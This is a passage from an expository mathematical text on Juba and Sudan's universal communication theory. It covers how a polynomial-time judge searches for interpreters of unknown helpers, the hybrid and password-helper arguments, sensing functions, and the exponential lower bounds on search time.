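which is the upper bound that Juba and Sudan give. The exponent of $n$ has doubled from $2k$ to $4k$, but the cost is now only singly exponential in $\ell$. The bound is generous, because it replaces the sum $J + T$ by a product.

The judge can do better still by giving shorter programs more time, as Levin's search usually does. In phase $i$, each program of $\ell$ bits, for every $\ell$ up to $i$, gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps for its whole trial. The $2^\ell$ programs of each length together use $2^i$ steps, so the phase takes $(i+1)2^i$ steps. If the right interpreter has $\ell$ bits and its trial takes $W$ steps, the judge finishes after about $2^{\ell+1} W (\ell + \log_2 W)$ steps. Juba and Sudan's 2011 proof uses a judge that draws candidate programs at random, and it leads to the same main factor of $2^\ell$. Each draw produces a particular program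 of $\ell$ bits with probability about $2^{-\ell}/\ell^2$, so the judge can expect to draw it after about $2^\ell \ell^2$ attempts.

### Interpreters of 10 and 20 bits

Suppose the right interpreter takes 1,024 steps per reply and the proof has 1,024 replies, so one run takes about a million steps. Suppose also that the interpreter is the first program of its length on the list. The table gives the approximate number of steps until the judge finds it, counting one run per candidate.

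| Schedule | 10-bit interpreter | 20-bit interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that halve down the list | $10^{622}$ | $10^{631{,}311}$ |
| Limits that fall by one step | $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Time allotted by length | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ |

With the halving schedule, brute force would finish before the judge on any input it can solve in fewer than $10^{622}$ steps. The judge's running time is still polynomial, but only because the definition holds the helper fixed while the inputs grow without limit.

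On a computer that does a billion steps per second, the schedule whose limits fall by one step takes about 24 minutes to find the 10-bit interpreter and about three million years to find the 20-bit one. Allotting time by length reduces these times to about a minute for the 10-bit interpreter and about a day for the 20-bit one. With the 1,900 runs per trial in the earlier example, all of these times would be roughly 1,900 times as long.

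Twenty bits is less than three characters of text. Finding the 40-bit header from earlier would take about 4,400 years, even with time allotted by length and one run per candidate, and a real printer driver is far longer than 40 bits.

### Why the polynomial depends on the helper

A universal judge runs in polynomial time with each helpful helper, but no single polynomial bounds its running time with all of them. Juba and Sudan show this with a helper that answers a question $x$ only if a long row of zeros follows it. For a judge that always finishes within about $n^k$ steps on inputs of length $n$, they require $|x|^{2k}$ zeros, where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. The helper is still helpful, since an interpreter can add the zeros in polynomial time. But the judge has time to write out the zeros only for questions of length up to about $\sqrt{n}$.

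The judge can therefore learn only the answers to much shorter questions from this helper, and it can work these out itself by applying the same procedure recursively. The total work is about $n^{k + k/2 + k/4 + \cdots} = n^{2k}$ steps, so the judge could solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time without any helper, and BPP would equal PSPACE.

### Helpers that often fail

The theorem assumes a helper that can answer every question in PSPACE, and no real machine is likely to be that powerful. Juba and Sudan's 2007 draft also applies trial and proof to the weaker kind of helper described earlier, which produces checkable evidence for only a fraction of the inputs. In this setting, the judge receives a stream of inputs from a fixed distribution and looks for two translators, one for its questions and one for the replies.

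The judge can learn little from a single failure, because the translators may be right and the helper may not know the answer. The judge therefore tests each pair of translators on a batch of inputs. It keeps the pair if the helper's replies contain valid evidence often enough, and otherwise moves on to the next pair. No background algorithm limits the number of tests, so Juba and Sudan make the batches larger as the search goes on to keep the total error small.

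The judge keeps testing its current pair and never commits to one permanently. It stores only its place in the list and a few counters. After polynomially many inputs, it has almost certainly produced evidence for at least a fraction $1/P(n)$ of them, where $P$ is a polynomial that depends on the helper. The search time is again exponential in the length of the translators.

### A proof of feasibility

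Neither version is meant as a practical program. Goldreich and colleagues, who extend the method to other goals, write, "We do not recommend actually implementing the solutions we provide." They present their universal strategies as feasibility results and as a first step towards learning when parties can overcome a lack of understanding, and with how much overhead. In a 2010 doctoral thesis, Juba also finds the overhead too severe for practical use when the two sides have no common background. A cleverer search would not remove the exponential dependence on the interpreter's length, because Juba and Sudan proved that every universal judge has it unless BPP equals PSPACE.

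## Why the judge can settle only what it can check

A judge that shared a language with the helper and trusted it completely could settle any question the helper can answer, simply by asking and believing the reply. Trial and proof works without a shared language, but only for problems that have interactive proofs, all of which lie in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan proved that no other method can go beyond PSPACE. For every problem outside it, every judge that runs in polynomial time fails with at least one helpful helper.

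The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is a standard example of a problem outside PSPACE. No computer can solve it for all programs, but in the theory the helper can be any function from conversations to replies, including one that always answers correctly. Juba and Sudan suggest that virus detection may be a practical problem of this kind.

The proof first shows that if no helper can fool a judge, the judge can decide only problems in PSPACE. It then shows that if some helper can fool the judge, a helpful one can too.

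### A judge that no helper can fool

Suppose a universal judge for a problem $L$ gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, whatever helper it faces. For a question $x$ of length $n$, let $p(n)$ bound the judge's expected running time with one particular helpful helper. By Markov's inequality, the judge finishes within $6p(n)$ steps with that helper with probability above 5/6.

Now replace this helper with one that always sends the message most likely to make the judge finish within $6p(n)$ steps. The replacement does at least as well, so the judge still finishes in time with probability above 5/6. Its probability of a wrong answer is still at most 1/3. The judge therefore finishes in time with the right answer with probability above

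$$\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A program with polynomial memory can work out what the replacement would send. In $6p(n)$ steps, the judge can toss at most $6p(n)$ coins and read and write at most that many bits. The program can therefore explore the possible conversations one branch at a time, as in the proof that IP lies within PSPACE, and compute the probability that the judge answers yes within $6p(n)$ steps. If this probability is above 1/2, the correct answer is yes; otherwise it is no. The program decides $L$ in polynomial memory without any helper, so $L$ is in PSPACE.

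The replacement helper contains no information about $L$, so all the information about the answer comes from the judge's program. The judge needs a helper only because it lacks the time to extract that information itself.

### The hybrid helper

On a problem outside PSPACE, some deceiver can therefore make the judge answer wrongly on some input $x$ with probability above 1/3. Juba and Sudan show how to turn this deceiver into a helpful helper that misleads the judge just as often, so the judge can be misled even if it only ever meets helpful helpers.

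Suppose that the judge, when it works on $x$ with the deceiver, never sends a message longer than 50 bits. We combine the deceiver with any helpful helper into a hybrid that follows three rules:

- If a message has at most 50 bits, the hybrid replies as the deceiver would.
- If a message starts with 51 zeros, the hybrid removes them and replies as the helpful helper would reply to the rest.
- It sends an empty reply to any other message.

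The hybrid keeps separate records for its two halves, so short messages never affect the helpful half. Any interpreter for the original helpful helper also works with the hybrid once it puts 51 zeros in front of every message. The hybrid therefore fully meets the definition of helpful, because one efficient interpreter gets the right answer on every input, including $x$, after any earlier conversation. But the judge sends only short messages when it works on $x$, so it receives exactly what the deceiver would have sent and gives the wrong answer as often as it would with the deceiver.

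Sending longer messages does not help the judge, because we choose the hybrid after fixing the judge. If the judge's longest message about $x$ has 5,000 bits, we choose a hybrid that requires 5,001 zeros. If the judge's messages have no maximum length, we pick a length that they exceed so rarely that the error stays above 1/3.

Storing the correct answer for $x$ in the judge's program does not help either. If deceivers could fool the judge on only finitely many inputs, adding a table of the correct answers for those inputs would give a judge that no helper can fool, and the problem would be in PSPACE after all. So a helpful helper can mislead the judge on infinitely many inputs.

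Even with plenty of time to try the interpreter for the hybrid, the judge would have no way to tell that its answers are the right ones. The failure is not due to a long search, as this interpreter is barely longer than the original one, since it only has to store the number of zeros.

A judge that trusts a helper it does not understand therefore has the same limit as a judge that understands the helper but does not trust it. Juba and Sudan had required a universal judge to be sound as a sensible precaution, and their theorem shows that dropping this requirement would not let the judge settle any more problems. However, the theorem guarantees only that each judge has some bad helper. A judge that believes every reply will do well with a truthful supercomputer that happens to use its language, but cannot tell whether it has found one.

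### How broad the class of helpers must be

The theorem depends on a class of helpers broad enough to include a supercomputer that gives persuasive but false answers to short messages and true answers to long ones. An engineer could object that nobody would build such a machine.

Excluding strange languages from the class would not avoid the problem, because the hybrid's dictionary only adds a row of zeros, much as an ordinary file format adds a header. The proof relies on the rule that a translated helper may reply with anything to messages outside its language. Real machines do send meaningless replies to malformed messages, but those replies would be very unlikely to form a convincing argument for a false answer by chance. The hybrid is a worst case, and the theorem gives no probability of encountering one.

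The limit disappears if the class of possible helpers is small enough. Suppose the judge knows that its helper either answers every halting question truthfully or inverts every answer. The judge can ask about a program that obviously stops and learn from the reply which helper it has. It can then settle any halting question without being able to check the answers, but only because it knows there are just two possibilities. A broader class could include a helper that answers all the easy test questions truthfully and gives a false answer only on $x$.

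### Which problems have a universal judge

Not every problem in PSPACE is known to have a universal judge, because a helper that can answer questions may be unable to prove its answers. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) studied this gap between deciding and proving in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*. A problem has a universal judge exactly when it has a competitive interactive proof, as they define it.

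A competitive interactive proof is an interactive proof in which the honest prover must be a randomised polynomial-time program whose only outside help is correct answers to its questions about the problem itself. Computing those answers does not count toward the prover's running time. Soundness must still hold against every possible cheating prover. Juba and Sudan state that a universal judge exists for a problem if and only if both the problem and its complement have competitive interactive proofs. The judge needs both because it has to verify "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

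One direction follows from the algorithm in the previous section. That algorithm used PSPACE-completeness only to turn the prover's replies into questions that the helper answers, and a competitive proof provides this conversion directly.

In the other direction, we use a universal judge as the verifier. The prover passes the judge's messages to the source of free answers and returns the replies. This source is itself helpful, so the judge answers correctly with probability at least 2/3. Stopping the judge after six times its expected running time lowers that probability by less than 1/6, so it accepts a true claim with probability above 1/2. It accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does, because the hybrid argument shows that a judge that succeeds with every helpful helper is also safe against deceptive ones. Repeating the protocol enough times distinguishes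 the two cases as reliably as needed. For the complement, the verifier accepts when the judge answers no.

Graph isomorphism meets the condition, as Goldreich and colleagues note. Suppose the prover can find out only whether two graphs are isomorphic. To prove they are not, it has to tell which of the two graphs the judge has shuffled, so it asks whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to the first one. To prove they are isomorphic, it has to find a renaming. It can attach the same distinctive tail of extra points to one point in each graph and ask whether the enlarged graphs are still isomorphic. If they are, the two points can correspond, so it leaves the tails in place and uses a new kind of tail for the next point. For graphs with 100 points, it needs at most 5,050 questions.

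The alarm question is harder. If some setting triggers the alarm, the engineer can find one with 100 yes-or-no questions. Proving by the sum-check protocol that no setting does requires the prover to compute sums that count alarm settings, and counting them appears much harder than telling whether any exist. A supercomputer that answers only alarm questions might therefore correctly answer that the controller is safe but be unable to prove it. The engineer avoids this difficulty with a helper that solves a PSPACE-complete problem.

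Bellare and Goldwasser show that the gap is probably real for some problems. They consider NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that the judge can check. They construct a problem in NP for which an efficient program cannot find the evidence even when it is given yes-or-no answers to instances of the problem. This result assumes that a computer that can guess can solve more problems than an ordinary one, even when both have double-exponential time. Under similar assumptions, some problems in NP are harder to prove interactively than to decide. These problems are in PSPACE but have no universal judge.

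### Checking a program instead of a prover

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had earlier studied a related task, in which the judge has a program that supposedly solves a problem and must decide whether to believe its output on a particular input. A program checker is an efficient algorithm that can run the program on inputs of its choice. With high probability, the checker returns the right answer if the program is correct on all inputs, and either the right answer or the verdict "BUGGY" if the program has errors.

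A program is easier to question than a prover because each of its outputs depends only on the current input, whereas a prover can adapt its reply to everything the judge has asked so far. The judge can therefore test a program by asking it the same question in two different lines of questioning and comparing the replies. Blum and Kannan proved that a problem has a program checker if and only if it and its complement have interactive proofs that are sound against cheating provers whose answers each depend only on the current question.

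Juba and Sudan compare the advantage to that of questioning several provers who cannot talk to each other. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a judge with two separated provers can verify yes-answers whose evidence is exponentially long, which is thought to be far more than it can verify with one. Their work also led to program checkers for the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

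Every problem with a universal judge also has a program checker. The converse is unlikely, because it would put all of EXP inside PSPACE. If EXP is larger than PSPACE, the judge can settle problems outside PSPACE for a class of helpers that lies between the two notions.

Goldreich and colleagues define this class. Each helper answers every message truthfully and without memory, but it may answer questions about any problem computationally equivalent to the judge's. The judge tries different ways of rewriting its questions and treats each rewriting, together with the helper, as a program to check. To do this, it needs only a program checker for its own problem. Such a judge exists for the hardest problems in EXP.

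A variant of the hybrid argument shows that this class also requires a program checker. Suppose some faulty program fools the judge on an input $x$, and the judge's questions about $x$ have at most 50 bits. Define a new problem whose answers to questions of up to 50 bits are whatever the faulty program outputs. If a question starts with 51 zeros, its answer is the original problem's answer to the rest of the question. The two problems are computationally equivalent, because the short questions need only a finite table. A truthful solver of the new problem therefore belongs to the class, yet it fools the judge on $x$. So the judge must be able to check its helpers even if they are all truthful, though the check can be weaker.

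The judge may also be able to use a helper with memory in this way, if the helper has a reset command. Goldreich and colleagues have the judge reset the helper before each question, so that its replies cannot depend on earlier ones. With a program checker, the judge can then use any helpful helper in the class. But the judge has to know the command in advance, and the same command has to work for every helper in the class.

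We may not be able to build even a program checker for the alarm question. The question is NP-complete, which means an efficient program can rewrite any question in NP as an alarm question. *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows how to check NP-complete problems only under a broader notion of checking and only if a special type of proof exists.

### Goals other than answers

People also use computers to print pages, move goods and look up the weather. To cover these uses, Goldreich and colleagues add an environment that can exchange messages with both the judge and the helper. In each round, all three parties read their messages, update their states and send new messages. A goal consists of a description of how the environment may behave and a function, called the referee, that classifies the history of the environment's states as a success or a failure.

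Some goals are one-shot, which means the referee looks at the state of the environment after the exchange ends. Deciding whether a controller has an alarm setting is one such goal, and the judge's answer is part of that final state.

Other goals are endless, as when an office computer has to keep printing whatever documents arrive. In the endless goals that Goldreich and colleagues mainly study, the referee gives a provisional verdict in each round: 1 for success, 0 for failure or $\bot$ for no verdict yet. The run succeeds if the referee gives 0 only finitely many times and 1 infinitely many times.

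Their simplest version of printing works one bit at a time. In round $r$, the environment gives the judge a bit $b_r$. The judge must send it to the printer in the next round, and the printer must print it in the round after. The referee then compares the printed bit with $b_r$. No amount of computing power would let the judge do this without a printer, and the printer needs hardly any. The theory therefore also applies to helpers that are weaker than the judge but have access to something it lacks.

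The referee exists only in the model, and the judge may never learn its verdict. For example, Juba and Sudan express Turing's imitation test as a goal in which the environment contains a human and a computer, and the judge succeeds if it correctly identifies each. This definition of success is clear, but it gives the judge no way to find out whether it has succeeded.

The judge needs its own substitute for the referee's verdict. Sensing is the judge's ability to tell from what it sees whether its goal is being achieved. Formally, a sensing function takes what the judge has seen so far and returns a positive or negative signal. For one-shot goals, it should have two properties:

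- Safety: if the signal is positive, the goal has been achieved, except with small probability.
- Viability: with the helper in question, some efficient strategy for the judge produces a positive signal.

A function that always signals success is viable but unsafe, and one that always signals failure is safe but not viable. In Juba's example, a program directs a warehouse robot over a network. If something blocks the sensors' view of the delivery point, the program may receive no positive signal even after the robot delivers the package. The missing signal is acceptable as long as the program can do something to get it, such as moving the obstruction or having another robot report the delivery.

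An interactive proof provides sensing for a decision problem. Its soundness makes the positive signal safe, and the signal is viable if some interpreter can get a complete proof from the helper.

### Where sensing is enough and where it is necessary

A judge can achieve its goal with every helper in a class if it has a sensing function that is safe and viable with each of them. For a one-shot goal, it tries strategies in turn, as in the search for an interpreter, and stops at the first positive signal.

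For an endless goal, viability means that the right strategy produces no more negative signals after some grace period, and safety means that a failing strategy keeps producing them. The judge follows one strategy at a time. It ignores negative signals during the grace period, because an earlier strategy may have left the printer in a bad state. After that, it switches to the next strategy as soon as it receives a negative signal. It eventually abandons each failing strategy it tries and keeps the right one when it reaches it. If the right strategy might produce a stray negative signal, the judge goes through the list repeatedly so that it can try that strategy again.

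For one-shot goals, sensing is also necessary. A judge that succeeds with every helper in a class must decide when to stop, and its stopping rule is a sensing function. The rule is viable because the judge does stop, and safe because the judge has almost always achieved its goal when it does. This result is weak on its own, since the rule may be safe only because every helper in the class is a good one.

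Some endless goals need no feedback. Goldreich and colleagues consider a goal divided into sessions. In each session, the environment gives the judge a text, and the session succeeds if the helper delivers a certain version of it at least once, whatever else it delivers. In session $i$, the judge tries the first $i$ strategies on its list in order and then ends the session. If the right strategy is number 40, every session from the fortieth onwards includes it and succeeds, provided the strategy works from whatever state the other strategies have left the helper in.

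An office could do the same with a printer whose format it doesn't know, by printing each new document in more formats than the last and never looking at the output. Eventually every pile would include the right page, but the office would never learn which format was right, and the piles would keep growing. The method works only because the referee ignores the wasted paper. In the earlier case of two printers, one of which inverts every bit, a single wrong bit counts as a failure, so trying both versions would fail.

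Even when an endless goal allows finitely many failures, sensing helps limit their number. If the judge learned of each failure only after an exponential number of rounds, it could still find the right strategy eventually, but it might fail in every round before the first report arrived. A sensing function that detects failure promptly avoids most of these failed rounds.

### A test for friendly helpers must resist hostile ones

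Goldreich and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of cases, a sensing function that is strongly safe with all helpful helpers is strongly safe with all helpers. Designing one for only the helpful ones is therefore no easier than guarding against every helper. For endless goals, strong safety means that the judge receives a negative signal within a bounded number of rounds after a failure, unless the run recovers.

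The proof uses the hybrid again. Suppose a hostile helper causes a failure that the sensing function misses with probability above $2\varepsilon$. Each miss is evident within a finite number of rounds, and in most such runs the judge's messages stay below some length. A hybrid that imitates the hostile helper for messages up to that length, and a good helper for longer ones, is helpful. The sensing function still misses the failure with probability at least $\varepsilon$, because excluding the rare runs with longer messages removes at most half of the original probability. So if a sensing function's error is below $\varepsilon$ for all helpful helpers, its error is at most $2\varepsilon$ for every helper.

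The hybrid argument depends on the time limit on detection. In the printing example without feedback, a function that always signals success is safe in the weaker sense with every suitable printer, because the office does succeed with them in the long run. With a printer that never prints, the same function keeps signalling success forever, wrongly. No finite part of the run proves that a negative signal will never come, so the hybrid argument does not apply.

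For one-shot goals, the theorem also implies that a judge that succeeds with every helpful helper must have a stopping rule that no helper can exploit, even if no hostile helper is expected. Juba concludes that designers who want compatibility with a wide range of devices will often need cryptographic techniques. In an example of self-repairing network software, the sensing depends on security features from IPsec, an extension of the Internet Protocol.

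## Why the judge's time must grow exponentially with the interpreter's length

Checking every answer protects the judge against lies and misreadings, but the judge still has to find an interpreter. Searching by trial and proof takes roughly twice as long for each extra bit in the interpreter's program. Juba and Sudan proved in their 2007 draft that, unless BPP equals PSPACE, any judge will face exponential growth with at least some helpful helpers. Their proof uses helpers that answer only those who know a password.

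### The length that counts

The exponent is the length of the shortest efficient interpreter, written in the judge's programming language, and does not depend on the size of the helper. If a 10-bit interpreter is enough to use a supercomputer that runs a trillion bits of software, the judge has only about 2,000 programs of up to ten bits to try. A pocket-sized device that needs a 60-bit interpreter could take more than $10^{18}$ trials. In the theory, a helper can be any function from conversations to replies, even one with no finite description, and the judge can still use it quickly if its interpreter is short.

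The lengths of the helper and its interpreter are easy to confuse because they sometimes grow together. A helper with a $k$-bit password and its interpreter must both store the password, so both descriptions grow with $k$. Goldreich and colleagues even state the cost in terms of the helper. They list all the helpers in a class and show that the number of times the judge fails can be exponential in the length of the helper's index on the list. The index identifies a helper but doesn't describe the machinery that all the helpers share. If $2^k$ helpers differ only in their passwords, the index and the password both take about $k$ bits.

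The choice of programming language matters more here than it did for description length alone. Changing the language changes the interpreter's length by at most a constant number of bits, but shortening the interpreter by 30 bits makes the search about a billion times faster. An engineer whose language has a built-in command for the supercomputer's format would find the interpreter almost immediately.

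No language gives every password a short program, though. There are $2^k$ passwords of $k$ bits but fewer than $2^{k-10}$ programs shorter than $k-10$ bits, so those programs can produce fewer than one in a thousand of the passwords. A judge can put some passwords at the top of its list, but most of the others must come late.

### A locked helper for every password

Take any helper $A$ that is helpful for a PSPACE-complete problem. For each string $\sigma$ of $k$ bits, we build a password-protected version $A_\sigma$, which follows three rules:

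- If a message starts with $\sigma$, it removes $\sigma$ and replies as $A$ would reply to the rest.
- It sends an empty reply to any other message.
- When it works out a reply, it ignores all earlier messages that lacked the password.

The original interpreter works with $A_\sigma$ once it puts $\sigma$ in front of every message. This makes its program longer by $k$ bits plus a constant and barely affects its running time. Because of the third rule, any number of wrong guesses does no damage, so the interpreter succeeds after any earlier conversation. Every $A_\sigma$ therefore meets the full definition of helpful.

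Any semantically closed class that contains $A$ also contains all these helpers. Putting $\sigma$ in front of a message is an efficient, invertible translation, so under the theory the locked helper speaks another language.

In their later paper on compatible beliefs, Juba and Sudan use a helper that requires the password only once. It stays silent until it receives the message $\sigma$ and then behaves like the original helper. The judge no longer has to repeat the password, but finding it is just as hard.

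### What a judge learns from silence

Suppose a universal judge needs, on average, only $2^{k/2} n^2$ steps with any helper that has a $k$-bit password, where $n$ is the length of the input. This judge would be much faster than one that tries every password, since $2^{k/2}$ is only the square root of the number of passwords. We can show that such a judge would not need a helper.

Choose passwords of $k = 4\log_2 n + 22$ bits. There are then about 4.2 million times $n^4$ passwords, and the judge's average running time is $2{,}048\,n^4$ steps. The argument has four steps:

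1. We stop the judge if it exceeds 20 times its average running time. This happens in at most one run in 20. With any of the locked helpers, the judge therefore finishes in time with the right answer with probability at least $2/3 - 1/20$, which is more than 0.61.
2. We now run the same judge with a helper that never replies. Each message starts with only one string of $k$ bits, and the judge has time for at most $40{,}960\,n^4$ messages. It therefore tries less than 1 percent of the passwords in any run, so there must be some password $\sigma$ that it tries in less than 1 percent of its runs.
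3. Until the judge sends $\sigma$, a conversation with $A_\sigma$ is identical to one with the silent helper. The judge must therefore give the right answer with probability above 0.60 in the silent conversation too.
4. The judge can supply the empty replies itself. It therefore solves a PSPACE-complete problem alone, in polynomial time and with an error that a majority vote can make as small as we like.

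This would make BPP equal to PSPACE. We don't need to know which password the judge missed, and it may differ for each input.

The password length $k$ has to grow with the input, but slowly. With inputs of 1,000 bits, $k$ is 62. If $k$ stayed fixed while the inputs grew, the judge would eventually have time to try every password, and there would be no contradiction. If $k$ were as large as $n$, the factor $2^{k/2}$ would no longer be polynomial, so a judge could solve the problem alone in that time without contradiction.

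The same calculation, with different constants, rules out a factor of $2^{ck}$ for any $c$ below 1. Juba and Sudan state the theorem for factors that grow more slowly than any exponential. In their later version, they show that if the judge's time stays polynomial in $n$ for passwords whose length grows even slightly faster than $\log n$, then BPP equals PSPACE. Trial and proof can achieve a factor of about $2^\ell$ for an interpreter of $\ell$ bits, so a better search of an unrestricted class would gain little.

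Checking does not help the judge find the password. An interactive proof lets the judge reject a wrong answer or accept a right one, but an empty reply gives it nothing to check, so it learns only that the password it tried was wrong.

### Why the theorem assumes that BPP and PSPACE differ

If BPP equalled PSPACE, the theorem would be false, because the judge could ignore the helper and solve the problem itself in polynomial time, whatever the password's length. Any lower bound of this kind therefore requires the assumption that BPP does not equal PSPACE.

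Researchers are far from proving that PSPACE is larger than BPP. A proof would also show that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time without coin tosses, and no one has proved that either. Showing that some problem in NP lies outside BPP would be enough, because PSPACE contains NP. But even the simpler question of whether P equals NP is unsettled. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

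Stronger assumptions about hard problems have recently failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a restricted version of the alarm question needs time exponential in the number of switches. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP to 95 percent, from 97, and the proof about the permanent then raised it to 96.

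The password theorem still holds despite this refutation, because its exponential bound comes from the number of passwords. It requires the judge's problem to be outside BPP, but not to take exponential time. The problem's difficulty still limits the search, because a judge that runs an exact algorithm in the background never has to search for longer than that algorithm takes. Suppose the best algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, or about $2^{99}$ for 1,000-bit inputs. For such inputs, the judge would do better to solve the problem directly than to search for a password much longer than 99 bits.

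### Passwords of 16, 32 and 64 bits

The table gives the time needed to try every password of a given length. On average, the judge finds a random password in half that time.

| Password length | Number of passwords | At a billion attempts a second | At a thousand attempts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds | 66 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 50 days |
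| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years | 585 million years |

The slower rate applies if each attempt has to wait a millisecond for the helper's reply, and a faster laptop would not shorten that wait. Even where speed does help, a search a million times as fast can only find interpreters up to 20 bits longer in the same time.

A password is also the easiest kind of secret to search for. The earlier estimate for a 40-bit header was 4,400 years because it allowed for a million-step proof with each candidate and for candidates of other lengths. If the judge knows that it is looking for a 40-bit password and that silence means a wrong guess, it can try every possibility in 18 minutes at a billion attempts a second. A judge facing an unknown helper doesn't know this. Silence may mean that the password is wrong or that the helper expects a different format.

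Sixty-four bits are only eight characters of text, so a trusted third party who knew the password could tell it to the judge in a few seconds.

### Counting failures instead of steps

Goldreich and colleagues prove a version that counts the judge's failures and needs no assumption about complexity classes. It applies to endless goals, such as printing a stream of documents, where in each round a referee declares success, failure or no result yet.

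The judge achieves its goal with $B$ errors if the average number of rounds with a verdict of failure is at most $B$, and so is the average number of rounds after which the referee stays undecided for at least $B$ more rounds. A delay therefore counts as an error only if it lasts at least $B$ rounds.

The goal must also be nontrivial, which means that a judge with a silent helper never gets a verdict of success, at least in some environment. Printing is nontrivial because a computer cannot print a page without a printer. Under these conditions, for every judge and every length $L$, some password of $L$ bits forces at least

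$$2^{(L-3)/2}$$

errors.

The proof starts with a random password. In each round the judge sends one message, which can match only one password. After $2^{L-1}$ rounds it has tried at most half of the passwords, so with probability at least 1/2 it has received only silence. If the referee counts every silent round as a failure, the judge then has $2^{L-1}$ failures. The average number of failures over all passwords is therefore at least $2^{L-2}$, so some password causes at least that many.

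The weaker bound allows for a referee that often gives no verdict. Suppose it declares a failure once every 100 rounds and is undecided in between. After 10,000 rounds it has declared only 100 failures, and no undecided stretch is as long as 100 rounds, so there are about 100 errors under the definition. In general, $m$ rounds without success contain at least about $\sqrt{m}$ errors. Taking the square root of $2^{L-1}$ and halving it gives the stated bound. Goldreich and colleagues attribute the square root to their definition of errors and give a referee for which it is unavoidable.

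The bound is about 91 errors for a 16-bit password, 23,000 for a 32-bit password and 1.5 billion for a 64-bit password. With a printer, every missing page is a failure, so the stronger bound of $2^{L-2}$ applies. For some 32-bit passwords, an office that doesn't know the password and sends the printer one document a second can expect to lose more than a billion documents over 34 years. If it knew the password, it would lose no more than with an unlocked printer.

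This version holds even if the judge has unlimited computing power, as long as the judge still cannot achieve the goal without a helper. More computation would not help the office choose which password to try next. This version does not replace the theorem about running time, because it doesn't cover yes-or-no questions. A judge can get some of those right without help by tossing a coin, so answering them does not count as a nontrivial goal in the strict sense. If the goal is a harder computation, the claim that no efficient judge can do it alone is again an assumption about complexity.

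Goldreich and colleagues have their helpers check the password in every round, so a judge that knows the password can succeed from any state of the helper, as their definition of "helpful" requires.

### Padding and the degree of the polynomial

Passwords raise the constant factor in the polynomial bound on the judge's running time. The polynomial's degree also depends on the helper, because some helpers require a long row of zeros after each question.

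Suppose a judge always finishes within $n^2$ steps on an input of $n$ bits, and the helper answers a question of length $q$ only if $q^4$ zeros follow it. On an input of 10,000 bits, the judge has $10^8$ steps, but it would have to write $10^{16}$ zeros to ask about that input. The longest question it can ask has 100 bits, because $100^4$ is $10^8$.

The judge could answer such short questions without the helper, so BPP would equal PSPACE. Juba and Sudan require the judge's error to be exponentially small in this argument, because the argument may need up to $10^8$ of these answers and a single wrong one could make the result wrong.

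A short interpreter can still take a long time to run. The interpreter for this helper needs only a loop that writes zeros and the number 4, but it is slow because it has to write out all the zeros.

Juba and Sudan separate the effect of the interpreter's length from that of its running time by limiting the password theorem to helpers that have an interpreter running within $n^c$ steps, for a fixed $c$. Adding a $k$-bit password keeps a helper within this limit, because the interpreter needs almost no time to write the extra prefix. The exponential growth in the judge's running time is therefore due only to the interpreter's length, and it remains even if the judge is promised that all its helpers have fast interpreters.

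### A helper that succeeds only sometimes

Juba and Sudan's weaker kind of helper, which produces checkable evidence for only some inputs, may be no more powerful than the judge. It runs in randomised polynomial time, but it has accumulated some "wisdom", which they model as a little extra information built into its program. This lets it answer some questions that the judge cannot.

The questions now come from the class MA, which contains the problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that a randomised judge can check. Let the judge draw inputs of length $n$ from a distribution $D_n$. The helper $A$ is helpful if there are efficient translators, $f$ for questions and $g$ for replies, and a polynomial $p$, such that for every length $n$ and every earlier conversation $m$,

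$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}\big[g(A_m(f(x))) \text{ is valid evidence for } x\big] \ge \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

The helper might, for example, find an alarm setting for one controller in a hundred. It never proves that a controller is safe, because the judge can check only yes-answers here. Helpers that meet this definition do exist. Juba and Sudan point to random logical formulas, which are like randomly designed controllers. The general problem seems hard, but for some distributions of formulas, a program can find evidence for a reasonable share of them.

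The judge can find usable translators with the batch tests described earlier. If a candidate pair is supposed to succeed on a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the inputs, the judge keeps it as long as at least a fraction $1/(2p(n))$ of the replies contain valid evidence. Round $j$ of testing uses on the order of $p(n)^2\, n j$ inputs.

The guarantee is weak, however. Suppose the working pair is in place $N$ on the judge's list. Once the judge has seen enough inputs, the proof promises evidence for at least a fraction

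$$\frac{1}{4(N+1)^2\, p(n)^2}$$

of them. If $N$ is 1,000 and the helper succeeds on one input in a hundred, this is about one input in 40 billion. The calculation is crude, and the judge may do much better. But $N$ is itself exponential in the length of the translators, so long translators can reduce the guaranteed success rate as well as increase the search time.

We can also put a password on this kind of helper. Suppose, as Juba and Sudan do in this setting, that the judge alone finds evidence for only a negligible share of the inputs. If it makes too few attempts to find the password, it gets no reply, so it can produce only evidence it could have found alone. The exponential lower bound therefore applies here too. Juba and Sudan prove a bound for a different helper, which replies to everything.

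### A helper that encrypts its replies

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Juba and Sudan's helper receives a question $x$ and replies with an encryption of $x$ under a fixed public key. The translator $f$ leaves the question unchanged. The translator $g$ contains the secret key and an efficient program that finds evidence for a noticeable share of the inputs. It decrypts the reply to recover $x$ and runs the program on $x$. If the key has $k$ bits, the translators' total length is proportional to $k$.

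This help is strange because $g$ does all the computation. A judge that had the program could run it directly on the question, but the definition lets $g$ see only the helper's reply. The example therefore shows how hard it can be to learn a language from black-box access. It does not show that a judge loses answers it had no other way to get.

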